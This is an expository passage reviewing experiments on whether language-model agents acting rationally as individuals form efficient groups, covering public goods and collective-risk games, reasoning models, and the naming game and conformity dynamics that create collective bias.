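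They also make the same mistakes. If both agents start with a 20 per cent chance of picking High, the rate is −0.4 for each, and training leads them to Low. A planner that compared the four combinations would pick High immediately. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* proves that, when agents share a policy and no small change to it would increase the reward, no single agent could increase the reward by changing its own policy, however large the change. Always picking Low meets that condition. The result guarantees a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be the one with the highest reward.

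The members of a team also don't need identical rewards. In a team of a thousand agents, each one can learn little about its own contribution from the team's score, so a designer can instead reward each agent for the difference it made to that score. If a team sorts 100 parcels and would have sorted 70 without agent 1, agent 1 gets 30. Agent 1 can't change the 70, so it increases its own reward exactly when it increases the team's score. The agents now receive different amounts, but each still has a reason to do whatever is best for the team given what the others do.

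Agents trained together may behave like a team without reasoning as a team. An agent that has learned to pick Low with its old partner will keep picking Low with a newcomer that picks High, and both will get nothing. Two team reasoners from different developers could each work out the best combination and pick High at their first meeting, if each knew the other reasoned this way. A developer can test for the difference by giving agents unfamiliar partners, or by changing the payoffs so that Low becomes the better choice.

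## Do rational members make a rational group?

The answer depends on which of the three views is right. An individualist expects rational members to reach an equilibrium, which may be good or bad for the group. A defender of group agents expects the group's organisation to matter more than its members' rationality. On the third view, that groups need concepts of their own, members who ask "what should we do?" should succeed in some games where members who each pursue their own payoff fail.

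Most of the evidence on language models comes from social dilemmas, in which each member gains by not cooperating, but everyone is better off if all cooperate. Researchers usually judge the groups by group efficiency.

### A benchmark for members and groups

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tested language models as individuals and as groups. For the game-theory test, they had copies of one model play each other in a second-price auction, a number-guessing contest, and one-shot and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, in which players put money into a shared pot that is multiplied and split equally. Models scored higher the closer they came to the equilibrium. People scored 0.72, and the only model to do better was Google's text-bison, with 0.78. For the test of collective rationality,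 the copies played games that reward cooperation or coordination, and almost all the models scored higher than people.

This looks like evidence that poor players make good teams, but the scoring produces part of the result. In the one-shot and ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, a model's score is the share of its choices that are defections, because defecting throughout is the only equilibrium outcome. In the infinitely repeated version, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, and there Zhou and colleagues score efficiency:

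efficiency = (actual payoff − lowest possible payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 40 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. A pair that always cooperates therefore scores 0 for game theory and (40 − 12)/(50 − 12) ≈ 0.74 for efficiency, while a pair that always defects scores 1 for game theory and about 0.34 for efficiency. Four of the six games in the game-theory test penalise cooperation in this way.

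Both rules are defensible because the games differ, and a model could do well on both tests by defecting only when it knew which round was the last. But a model that cooperates out of habit will look worse than people on the first test and better on the second, even if it has no special skill at working in groups.

The coordination games are better evidence, because the best outcome for the group in these games is also an equilibrium. The models did well partly because they chose more consistently than people do. They did worse in a game where both players gain by matching but each prefers to match on a different option, and most pairs never learned to take turns.

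The models date from 2022 to 2024 and include Bard and Llama 2, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The human scores come from other researchers' experiments.

### A game with a shared risk

A researcher can test whether players cooperate out of habit or in response to the payoffs by varying the payoffs until cooperation is pointless. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, did this with a game first used to study collective action on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

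If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40(1 − p) units.

| Probability of disaster if the pool falls short | Expected payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone contributes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **p = 0** | 40 | 20 |
| **p = 0.3** | 28 | 20 |
| **p = 0.8** | 8 | 20 |

The group does better by contributing nothing if p is below 1/2, and by contributing exactly 120 if p is above 1/2.

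For any p below 1, the players' totals are in equilibrium only if everyone contributes nothing, or if the pool is exactly 120 and nobody contributes more than 40p. If the pool is going to fall short, anyone who is contributing would gain by stopping. If it is going to exceed 120, someone could contribute 2 less and the group would still reach the target. If it will be exactly 120, a player who contributes x keeps 40 − x. The best alternative is to contribute nothing, miss the target and keep 40(1 − p) on average, so the player has no reason to switch as long as x is at most 40p. Six players who contribute at most 40p each can reach 120 only if p is at least 1/2.

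When p is below 1/2, the individual and group standards agree, because contributing nothing is the only equilibrium and also the best outcome for the group. Above 1/2, the game is more like the Stag Hunt. At p = 0.8, everyone contributing 20 is an equilibrium, and so is nobody contributing. It is even an equilibrium for four players to contribute 30 each while two contribute nothing, because each of the four keeps 10 and would expect only 8 by contributing nothing.

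### Contributing when there is nothing to protect

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind firms might deploy in large numbers. In the first experiment, six copies of one model played ten games together at each of eleven levels of risk, from p = 0 to p = 1. The last two columns of the table cover all eleven levels. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

| Model | Average contribution at p = 0 | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
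|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

When the risk p is 0, contributing is a dominated action because it costs the contributor money and helps nobody, so neither caution nor kindness can explain it. Yet four of the five models contributed about as much at p = 0 as at any other level. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at p = 0 but about 20 units at every positive risk, however small. Strong risk aversion could explain that, since a very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a gamble with a small chance of ending up with nothing. People playing under the same rules responded to the size of the risk. Half of the human groups reached the target at p = 0.9, and none did at p = 0.1.

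The success rates are a poor guide to efficiency. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's copies kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen's copies typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, then almost all contributed nothing in the last. That left the pool at about 108, short of the target, and wasted everything they had contributed. At p = 0.8, a player that has contributed 18 units expects to keep 0.2 × 22 = 4.4, while each member of a group that never contributed would expect 8. The last-round defection was not shrewd, because Qwen's copies skipped the contribution just as often when it would have saved the group.

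The wording of the prompt explains some of this behaviour. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording alone made little difference. When the neutral prompt also said that only the player's own final payoff mattered, average contributions at p = 0 fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, while Grok still contributed 36.7. But Claude and Gemini contributed about 20 at p = 0.1. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk (7.7 at p = 0.1) to the equal share at high risk (20.1 at p = 0.9).

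Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't seem to be the reason. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target would pay more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount. Testing only what the models know would have made them look like more rational players than they were.

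### Fixed partners and mixed groups

One possible defense of the models is that a sensible contribution depends on what the others will do, so Huynh and colleagues also put one model in a group with five scripted players. Depending on the game, all five always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4, or copied the group's average.

With five players that always contribute 0, the pool can't exceed 40. With five that always contribute 4, it reaches 120 after six rounds without any contribution from the model. In both cases, the model's best response is to contribute nothing. With five that always contribute 2, the outcome depends on whether the model contributes 20 units, so it should contribute 20 if p is above 1/2 and nothing if p is below. The models contributed exactly the best-response amount in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 that amount was the equal share,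 which they tended to contribute anyway.

A model starts with no information that its partners follow a script, so it can reasonably contribute for a few rounds to find out how they behave. Once the pool has reached 120, or can no longer reach it, any further contribution is wasted. With partners that always contributed 4, Grok contributed another 16.2 units after that point and Qwen contributed 8.1, while the other three models contributed about 1 unit or less. Some of this waste may be due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt did not show the running total.

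The models responded to their partners, but not in the way that game theory recommends. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions. The risk, including its interaction with the partners' behaviour, explained at most 5 per cent. If a player had always given its best response, the risk would have explained half of the variation.

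An efficient group can fail when a different model replaces one member. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target because each contributed exactly 20, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 coped with the same replacement because they contributed slightly more than necessary, although this surplus was inefficient when all the members were the same model.

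### Which model spreads

Firms may keep or copy the agents that earn the most, so it matters which models do well in mixed groups. Huynh and colleagues made a payoff table from the average payoffs in their games, as in empirical game-theoretic analysis. They then used it to simulate a population in which agents tend to imitate others that earn more.

All players in a group face the same risk, so one that contributes less always has a higher expected payoff than one that contributes more, unless the disaster is certain. If the whole population is one group of six, agents compare themselves only with each other. Selection then favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its partners, and the groups did worse. At p = 0.9, they reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when a model was picked at random.

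In a population of 30 that is repeatedly divided at random into groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. To see why, suppose that p = 0.9 and that a Qwen agent that contributes 18 units joins five Gemini agents that contribute 20 each. The pool ends at 118, which is short of the target, so each agent has only a 0.1 chance of keeping its remaining units. The Qwen agent expects 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 units and each Gemini agent expects 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the Qwen agent does better than the others in its group. But it does much worse than the Gemini agents in groups that reached the target, who keep 20 units each. A population of six has only one group, so there the Qwen agent has the highest expected payoff.

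The switch from Qwen to Gemini happened with only seven or eight agents. Only the range of comparison had changed, not how rational any model was. Which model wins is less certain than this mechanism, because it depended on which models were available and how strongly agents favoured higher payoffs. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations.

The study covers one game, in English, with one model from each of five companies. Qwen and Grok ran without a reasoning mode, so models that reason for longer might do better.

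### Does better reasoning help the group?

The first experiments on this question suggested that rational members do not make a rational group. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game in which each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them all. The contributions are doubled and split equally, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50. In a single round, it is therefore individually rational to keep the points, although each player would have 200 points if everyone contributed and only 100 if nobody did.

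GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it write out fifteen steps of reasoning first, it contributed in about a third of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by 58 per cent. The researchers then compared pairs of related models. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 one-shot games, with the model that does not reason at length listed first in each pair.

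| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking** | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

Reasoning made most of these models more rational by the individual standard, because it made them better at avoiding a dominated action. But it reduced what the group earned. When four copies of a model played ten rounds together, the GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups gained 740, out of the 4,000 that full cooperation would gain. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points while they contributed, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less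 often and o1 contributed more often, but cooperation in evenly mixed groups settled just below 50 per cent.

Game theory expects self-interested players to behave this way in a single round, but o1's choices were not necessarily rational over ten rounds. Suppose all four players contribute until someone doesn't, then keep their points in every later round. Each gets 200 points a round by contributing. A lone defector gets 250 once and 100 in every later round. By the condition given earlier for repeated games, cooperation is an equilibrium if δ ≥ (250 − 200)/(250 − 100) = 1/3. The prompt described future interactions as uncertain, and the players soon saw that the game was continuing. An agent that thought another round was only 40 per cent likely could have cooperated rationally, provided it expected the others to follow the same rule. The o1 groups may have failed because their members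 reasoned only about the current round's payoffs.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two institutions. Only one let its members spend a token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking three away. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared among each institution's members. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything, and 40 if none contributed.

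Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 per cent of its choices. The four models without extended reasoning never contributed that little. In its explanations, o1-mini often wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

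But the title overstates the result. The low and medium settings of o3-mini contributed about 9 and 11 tokens and rarely or never free-rode. The reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting were each tested in only one run. The high setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned just under 37 a round, less than it would have earned if no one had contributed. Punishment is a likely cause, since each token spent on it reduces the group's total by four, while a reward only moves a token from one member to another. People had relied mainly on punishment, whereas all the language models preferred rewards.

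Both studies show that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but they don't show that it always does. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level of cooperation barely changed when it reasoned. An agent that reasons about a dilemma still has to decide which payoff to maximise and over how many rounds, and neither study's prompts gave it a goal.

### Other kinds of intelligence

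Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reached a similar-sounding conclusion from a very different experiment. Seven agents, built on tiny language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource such as a charging station. The resource had capacity for between one and six agents at once and overloaded if more tried to use it. "Intelligence" meant using different models, letting each agent adjust its behaviour after every round, and letting similar agents form groups, not improving the agents' reasoning.

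When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, these additions generally caused more overloads than the simplest population did. When it could serve more than half, they nearly eliminated overloads. The effect on the group depended on the ratio of capacity to agents, which a designer can know in advance.

The comparison is too favourable to the simplest population, though. That population consisted of calculated coin flips, with odds set to match the capacity. If seven agents share a resource with room for one, and each tries with probability 1/7, the resource overloads in about 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 91.5 per cent for the agents with all three additions. But the coin flips would also leave the resource idle about a third of the time, which a count of overloads ignores.

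Johnson also reports that some agents won 84 per cent of rounds while the system was failing. But an agent wins by holding back when the resource overloads, so one that never tried to use it would have won 91.5 per cent. The winners mostly stayed away from a resource that nobody could use, so they hardly gained at the group's expense.

### Hundreds of agents

Few experiments have used large groups, because querying every agent in every round is expensive. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this expense in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by asking a model to describe a strategy and then turn it into a short program. The prompt asked for either a selfish or a collective attitude. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a total of 9,216 programs, which played twenty-round games in groups of up to 256. Each program was given only the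 number of players who had cooperated in the previous rounds.

The researchers used three games: a public goods game, a threshold game in which half the players have to contribute, and a game with a shared resource that regrows if players don't take too much. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows the efficiency of the resulting groups, where 0 per cent is the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent is the best. The share of users with a collective attitude is in brackets.

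| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% (40%) | 4% (11%) |
| **Threshold** | 57% (18%) | 23% (9%) |
| **Shared resource** | 91% (56%) | 15% (19%) |

A player loses more by cooperating in the larger public goods game. Contributions are doubled and shared, so a player that contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Cooperators are also less likely to have only cooperators as partners. If half the users choose a collective attitude, one user in eight will have three partners who all chose it, but practically none will have 63 partners who all did.

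The result is consistent with the collective-risk study by Huynh and colleagues, in which a larger population favoured the fair contributor. They enlarged the population but kept the groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups within a fixed population of 512. In both studies, cooperation survived best when agents met in small groups drawn from a larger population, because the more successful groups could then serve as examples.

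A collective attitude was not enough for efficiency either. In the threshold game with 64 players, everyone gets 2 points if at least 32 contribute, and each player that doesn't contribute keeps 1 more point. The best total is 64 × 2 + 32 = 160, when exactly 32 contribute. If all 64 contribute, the total is only 128, or about 75 per cent on the efficiency scale. All three models did best when roughly half the programs were selfish, and the most cooperative groups contributed too much. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 Gemini programs reached only about half the best result even when all of them had a collective attitude.

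The threshold game poses a problem for team reasoning. Gold and Sugden's argument requires one best combination of actions, but in this game the total is the same whichever 32 of the 64 players contribute. A player that asks "what should we do?" learns that half should contribute, but not whether it belongs to that half. Numbered players could agree that the first 32 will contribute, but these players were anonymous and couldn't communicate.

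The models used little reasoning when they wrote the programs, and the simulated users chose based only on payoffs, with no brand loyalty. Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk, not as forecasts.

### Learning the rules of a shared orchard

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test. Teams of five agents had to discover the rules of small grid worlds. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps in the same world, and the agents could keep notes between trials. They could not communicate, and they were told in the prompt that each agent's score would count only the apples it ate itself. The eight models included GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

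In one world, the agents shared an orchard. An apple's value depended on its colour and ripeness, and a picked apple could grow back only while others still hung nearby, so a patch picked bare stayed bare for the rest of the trial. By the last trial, agents running GPT-6 Sol had learned 78 per cent of the apples' values, and those running Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had each learned 76 per cent. Yet the Claude agents scored 13.5 on average, the GPT-6 Sol agents 10.2 and the DeepSeek agents 8.9. The Claude agents picked 72 per cent of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 37 per cent for DeepSeek, and they left more apples hanging, which let others grow back.

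All the teams exhausted the orchard. Most did so early in every trial and did not improve with experience, though picking the last apples would do no harm just before a trial ends, when they can't regrow in time. The Claude teams kept the orchard going much longer, especially in the second trial, but then became less patient. After the first trial, one of their agents had written that it should never take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile. One wrote: "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

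The agent's rivals were copies of itself. The prompt didn't say so, and each copy saw a different part of the orchard, so none could assume that the others would do exactly as it did. Still, all five agents had the same training, and their reasoning led them to abandon a policy that had worked well for all of them.

They may have been right as individuals. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care only about their own score and others to care about the group. In the orchard, the selfish agents scored higher no matter how many of the others cooperated. This makes the orchard a true social dilemma, and an agent that learns to stop waiting has correctly learned that waiting is against its own interests.

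In the other world, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a polluted river, which required the agents to discover how to combine tools. Almost every model did better in the second trial, once it had learned some of the combinations. After that, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In one team of GPT-6 Luna agents, one ate 39 apples in a trial without going near the river, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none. Division of labour can be efficient, and the Claude teams kept the river clean even as fewer of their agents did the work. But the GPT-6 teams cleaned less overall and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

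In a team of five different models, the Claude agent kept cleaning the river even though it noticed that others had stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but the Claude agent collected far fewer than it had when working with its copies. In the orchard, it soon stopped holding back, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did in teams of the other models. One agent can clean the river for everyone, but it can't preserve the orchard by holding back, because the others can take the apples it leaves.

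These results come from three versions of each world. Guo and colleagues also did not calculate the best score a team could have reached in the orchard, so we can rank the teams but can't tell how far each fell short of full efficiency.

### From the members to the group and back

We can't safely infer whether a group is rational from whether its members are, or the reverse. o1 avoided dominated actions but belonged to an inefficient group, while GPT-4o chose them and belonged to an efficient one. Gemini had a perfect record in the collective-risk game, but it contributed just as much when there was no risk, so its record doesn't show that it weighed the risk. The agents that emptied the orchards weren't necessarily foolish, because each of them got more by picking fast.

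Individualists can accept the failures in true dilemmas, which their theory predicts. The collective-risk game is harder for them to explain. At p = 0 their theory predicts a single equilibrium, which is also the best outcome for the group, yet four of the five models did not reach it. To predict what those groups did, one would have had to know the models' habits as well as the payoffs. Qwen, for example, skipped the last payment.

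The experiments are a weaker test of the view that groups can be agents. None of these teams could talk, adopt a common plan or appoint a coordinator, so none was organised in the way List and Pettit require of a group agent.

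## Can a group's behaviour be predicted from members tested alone?

In most of the games so far, each agent could gain at the others' expense, which explains many of the groups' failures. But the three views also differ on groups whose members all want the same thing. If groups differed from their members only because of conflicts of interest, testing one member should show what a group with a shared goal will do. Experiments on how AI agents settle on a shared word show that whether one member's test predicts the group's behaviour depends on what the test measures.

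### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how people come to share a name for something without anyone deciding on it. A version for AI agents works as follows:

1. Each agent in the group starts with an empty memory.
2. A computer draws two agents at random, and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's pick.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
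4. Each agent remembers both words and the result, but keeps only its five most recent interactions.
5. The computer draws another pair, and continues until nearly all recent pairs have matched or time runs out.

No agent sees the whole group or learns that there is one. The prompt describes a two-player game, and the agent responds with the next word. Agents gain points only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the group.

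As in Hi-Lo, the two agents in a pair always get the same payoff. But here neither word is better, so an agent should say whichever word it thinks its partner is more likely to say. The group is in equilibrium and earns as much as it can if everyone says the first word or if everyone says the second. The payoffs give no reason to expect one outcome rather than the other.

### How neutral agents produce a biased group

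Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 copies of a model and ten letters instead of the two words. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models. In every model's groups, one letter became dominant, usually within about 15 rounds of 24 pairings each.

Some letters won much more often than others. This is a collective bias, a bias in the group's results that arises from the agents' interactions. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 agents favoured some letters even though the individual agents had no significant preference on their first pick. Two other Llama models did have a first-pick preference.

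The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 70B using only the letters Q and M. On its first pick, an agent chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. It nearly always repeated its letter after one match and switched after one mismatch, and neither habit favours Q or M. The bias appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had said M to a partner's Q, and then Q to a partner's M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. By the third interaction, agents were choosing M 56.3 per cent of the time overall, which put more Ms in other agents' memories and made M still more common.

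Both replies are reasonable, because an agent with either history has heard each letter once and so has little reason to expect one over the other. The standard for individual rationality allows either choice, and the agents' habits in such cases determine which letter the group adopts.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be repeating what they learned in training. They described the game to 14 models, most of which recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful word is a good move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that every model they asked thought it was playing against a single partner. If the agents had rigidly repeated their first successful word, different pairs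 would have settled on different words and the group would have stayed divided. An agent also can't work out which word should win just from knowing the game. For predicting a group's behaviour, being able to measure the agents' habits matters more than where those habits come from.

### Preferences amplified, created and reversed

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured those habits directly in four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. It used eleven pairs of words, many with a social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". All the agents in a group ran the same model.

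To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded each model's policy once and reused it. With two words, an interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states. The researchers turned each state into a prompt and recorded the probability the model gave each word. Simulated agents then chose words at random with those probabilities.

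In an earlier version of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked this shortcut against text that Phi-4 generated. They used a memory of three interactions and ran 1,000 trials for each of 64 states. The stored probabilities differed significantly from the model's answers in four states, about as many as chance would produce. Groups of live models also settled on each word about as often as the simulated groups did.

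The researchers then compared an agent's first pick, made with an empty memory, with the results of 1,000 games among 24 agents. They found three effects:

- **Amplification:** Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" on their first pick, and their groups favoured it more strongly.
- **Creation:** the same two models had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
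- **Reversal:** both models leaned towards "straight" over "gay" on their first pick, but their groups settled on "gay" more often.

Agents that behaved similarly alone could also behave very differently in groups. Agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his". Qwen agents were close to neutral on every pair of words, but their groups ranged from nearly neutral to strongly biased.

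A fixed preference can't explain all this. In the standard mathematical model of the naming game, agents may have a constant preference for one word, and their interactions can only amplify it. To create or reverse a preference, agents have to respond differently to different histories.

### Why the size of the group matters

GPT-4o agents have no initial preference between "White" and "African". The table shows how often groups of them settled on "African".

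| Number of agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| **3** | 59.9% |
| **10** | 72.0% |
| **100** | 98.1% |
| **1,000** | 100% |

With every model and pair of words, one word won more often as the group grew, until it won every time the group reached agreement. Two Llama agents were enough for this to happen with "short" and "tall", but Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" remained partly unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. The simulations went up to a million agents, according to Quadir's summary for City St George's, University of London.

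A group's size can also change which word it favours. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. A developer who tested one agent and then a team of four would have missed it.

Small groups are less predictable because early luck affects them more. If ten agents each toss a coin to choose their first word, about a third of the time one word will get at least seven picks. That early lead soon fills most of the agents' memories, and the group may settle on that word within a few rounds. With 1,000 agents, a 70 per cent lead practically never happens by chance. The group stays near an even split for longer, which gives small differences in the agents' habits time to accumulate. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) finds that larger populations also suppress random drift in a version of the game without rewards.

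Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on either "old" or "young", or on either "less" or "more", and a few small Qwen groups failed with "husband" and "wife". Unlike the biases, these failures make a group less efficient. Agents in an evenly divided group match half the time and average 25 points per interaction, instead of the 100 they would each get if they all agreed. A group that settles on the word its members initially disfavoured still gets 100.

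### Predicting a very large group

In a very large group, luck averages out, so an equation can replace the simulation. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Flint and colleagues derived the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

The left side is the rate at which that share changes. The term −xₖ accounts for agents leaving state k when a new interaction updates their memories, and the double sum accounts for agents entering it. A randomly drawn agent is in state i and its partner in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that their next words put the agent in state k. The values of Pₖ(i, j) come directly from the stored policy. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because it treats each agent as if it met the group's average.

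A simpler game shows how one policy can produce all three effects. Suppose agents remember only their last interaction and always repeat their word if it matched their partner's. After a mismatch, one agent has said A and the other B. Let s be the sum of their probabilities of saying A next. If the policy treats the two words alike, s is 1.

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn agent says A. The agent and its partner both say A with probability p². The agent says A to a partner's B with probability p(1 − p), and B to a partner's A with the same probability. The mean-field equation then becomes

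dp/dt = p² + sp(1 − p) − p = (s − 1)p(1 − p).

If s is 1, the share saying A has no tendency to rise or fall. If s is 1.1, the share rises until everyone says A, whether the first picks favour A, favour B or are evenly split. Even when only 40 per cent of first picks are A, it reaches 99 per cent after about 50 interactions per agent. A test of first picks would measure the starting value of p but not s, which determines the result.

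With a memory of five interactions, the group's starting point can matter too. Flint and colleagues found that, for most models and word pairs, agreement on the usual winner was stable, and agreement on the other word was sometimes stable as well. When both are stable, a large group that starts with empty memories always reaches the usual winner, but a group that already agrees on the other word can keep using it. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, which explains why large groups never settled.

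The equation can therefore predict which of two equally good equilibria the group will reach, while the payoffs alone can't. But it needs a measured policy to do so.

### When agents can see the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which every agent can see all the others, unlike the naming game, where agents never see what the rest of the group is doing. Each of 50 copies of a model held one of two opinions, for example in favour of renewable energy or of fossil fuels. At each step, a computer picked one agent, showed it a shuffled list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory and received no reward.

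Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority pull, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, it chooses at random. The bias, h, measures how far the agent leans towards one opinion regardless of the majority. With an h of 0.1, an agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when 45 per cent of the group hold the first and 55 per cent hold the second.

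Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If three quarters of the group hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 17 per cent of the time. A large group that starts evenly divided will therefore move towards the first opinion. But if more than about 60 per cent start with the second opinion, the group settles with more than 95 per cent supporting the second, even though every member leans towards the first.

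A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. When β is 2, the bias must be below about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent did for GPT-5 mini. They then ran groups in which 95 per cent of the agents started with the opinion their model leaned against. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the group would stay with that opinion and for which it would recover.

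Temporary pressure can have a permanent effect on a group. In one experiment, researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents, and later removed them. The group kept the newcomers' opinion. The remaining agents had no memory of the newcomers, but each could see the majority that the newcomers had helped to create.

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether group size mattered, using three models, three pairs of opinions and groups of 20 to 500 agents. As the group grew, the majority pull stayed about the same or rose, while the bias tended to fall. Both changes make it easier for a group to get stuck. For example, if β is 2 and the bias falls from 0.3 to 0.2, a group that would always have recovered may no longer always do so. However, earlier experiments by De Marzo and others found that agents followed a given majority less strongly in larger groups,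 so the effect of group size may not always run in the same direction.

### Which measurements predict the group

Testing members alone can predict a group's behaviour, at least in these simple games, if the tests cover the situations that members will meet in the group. A preference measured in isolation does not reliably predict it. In the naming game, a test of an agent's first pick covers only one of the 1,365 memory states. In the opinion experiment, a test would have to show the agent majorities of different sizes.

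A forecast can fail badly if it leaves out one feature of the situation. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent was a copy of the small model Mistral 7B and was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post. If 2 out of 10 had shared it, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. If 20 out of 100 had shared it, which is the same proportion, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

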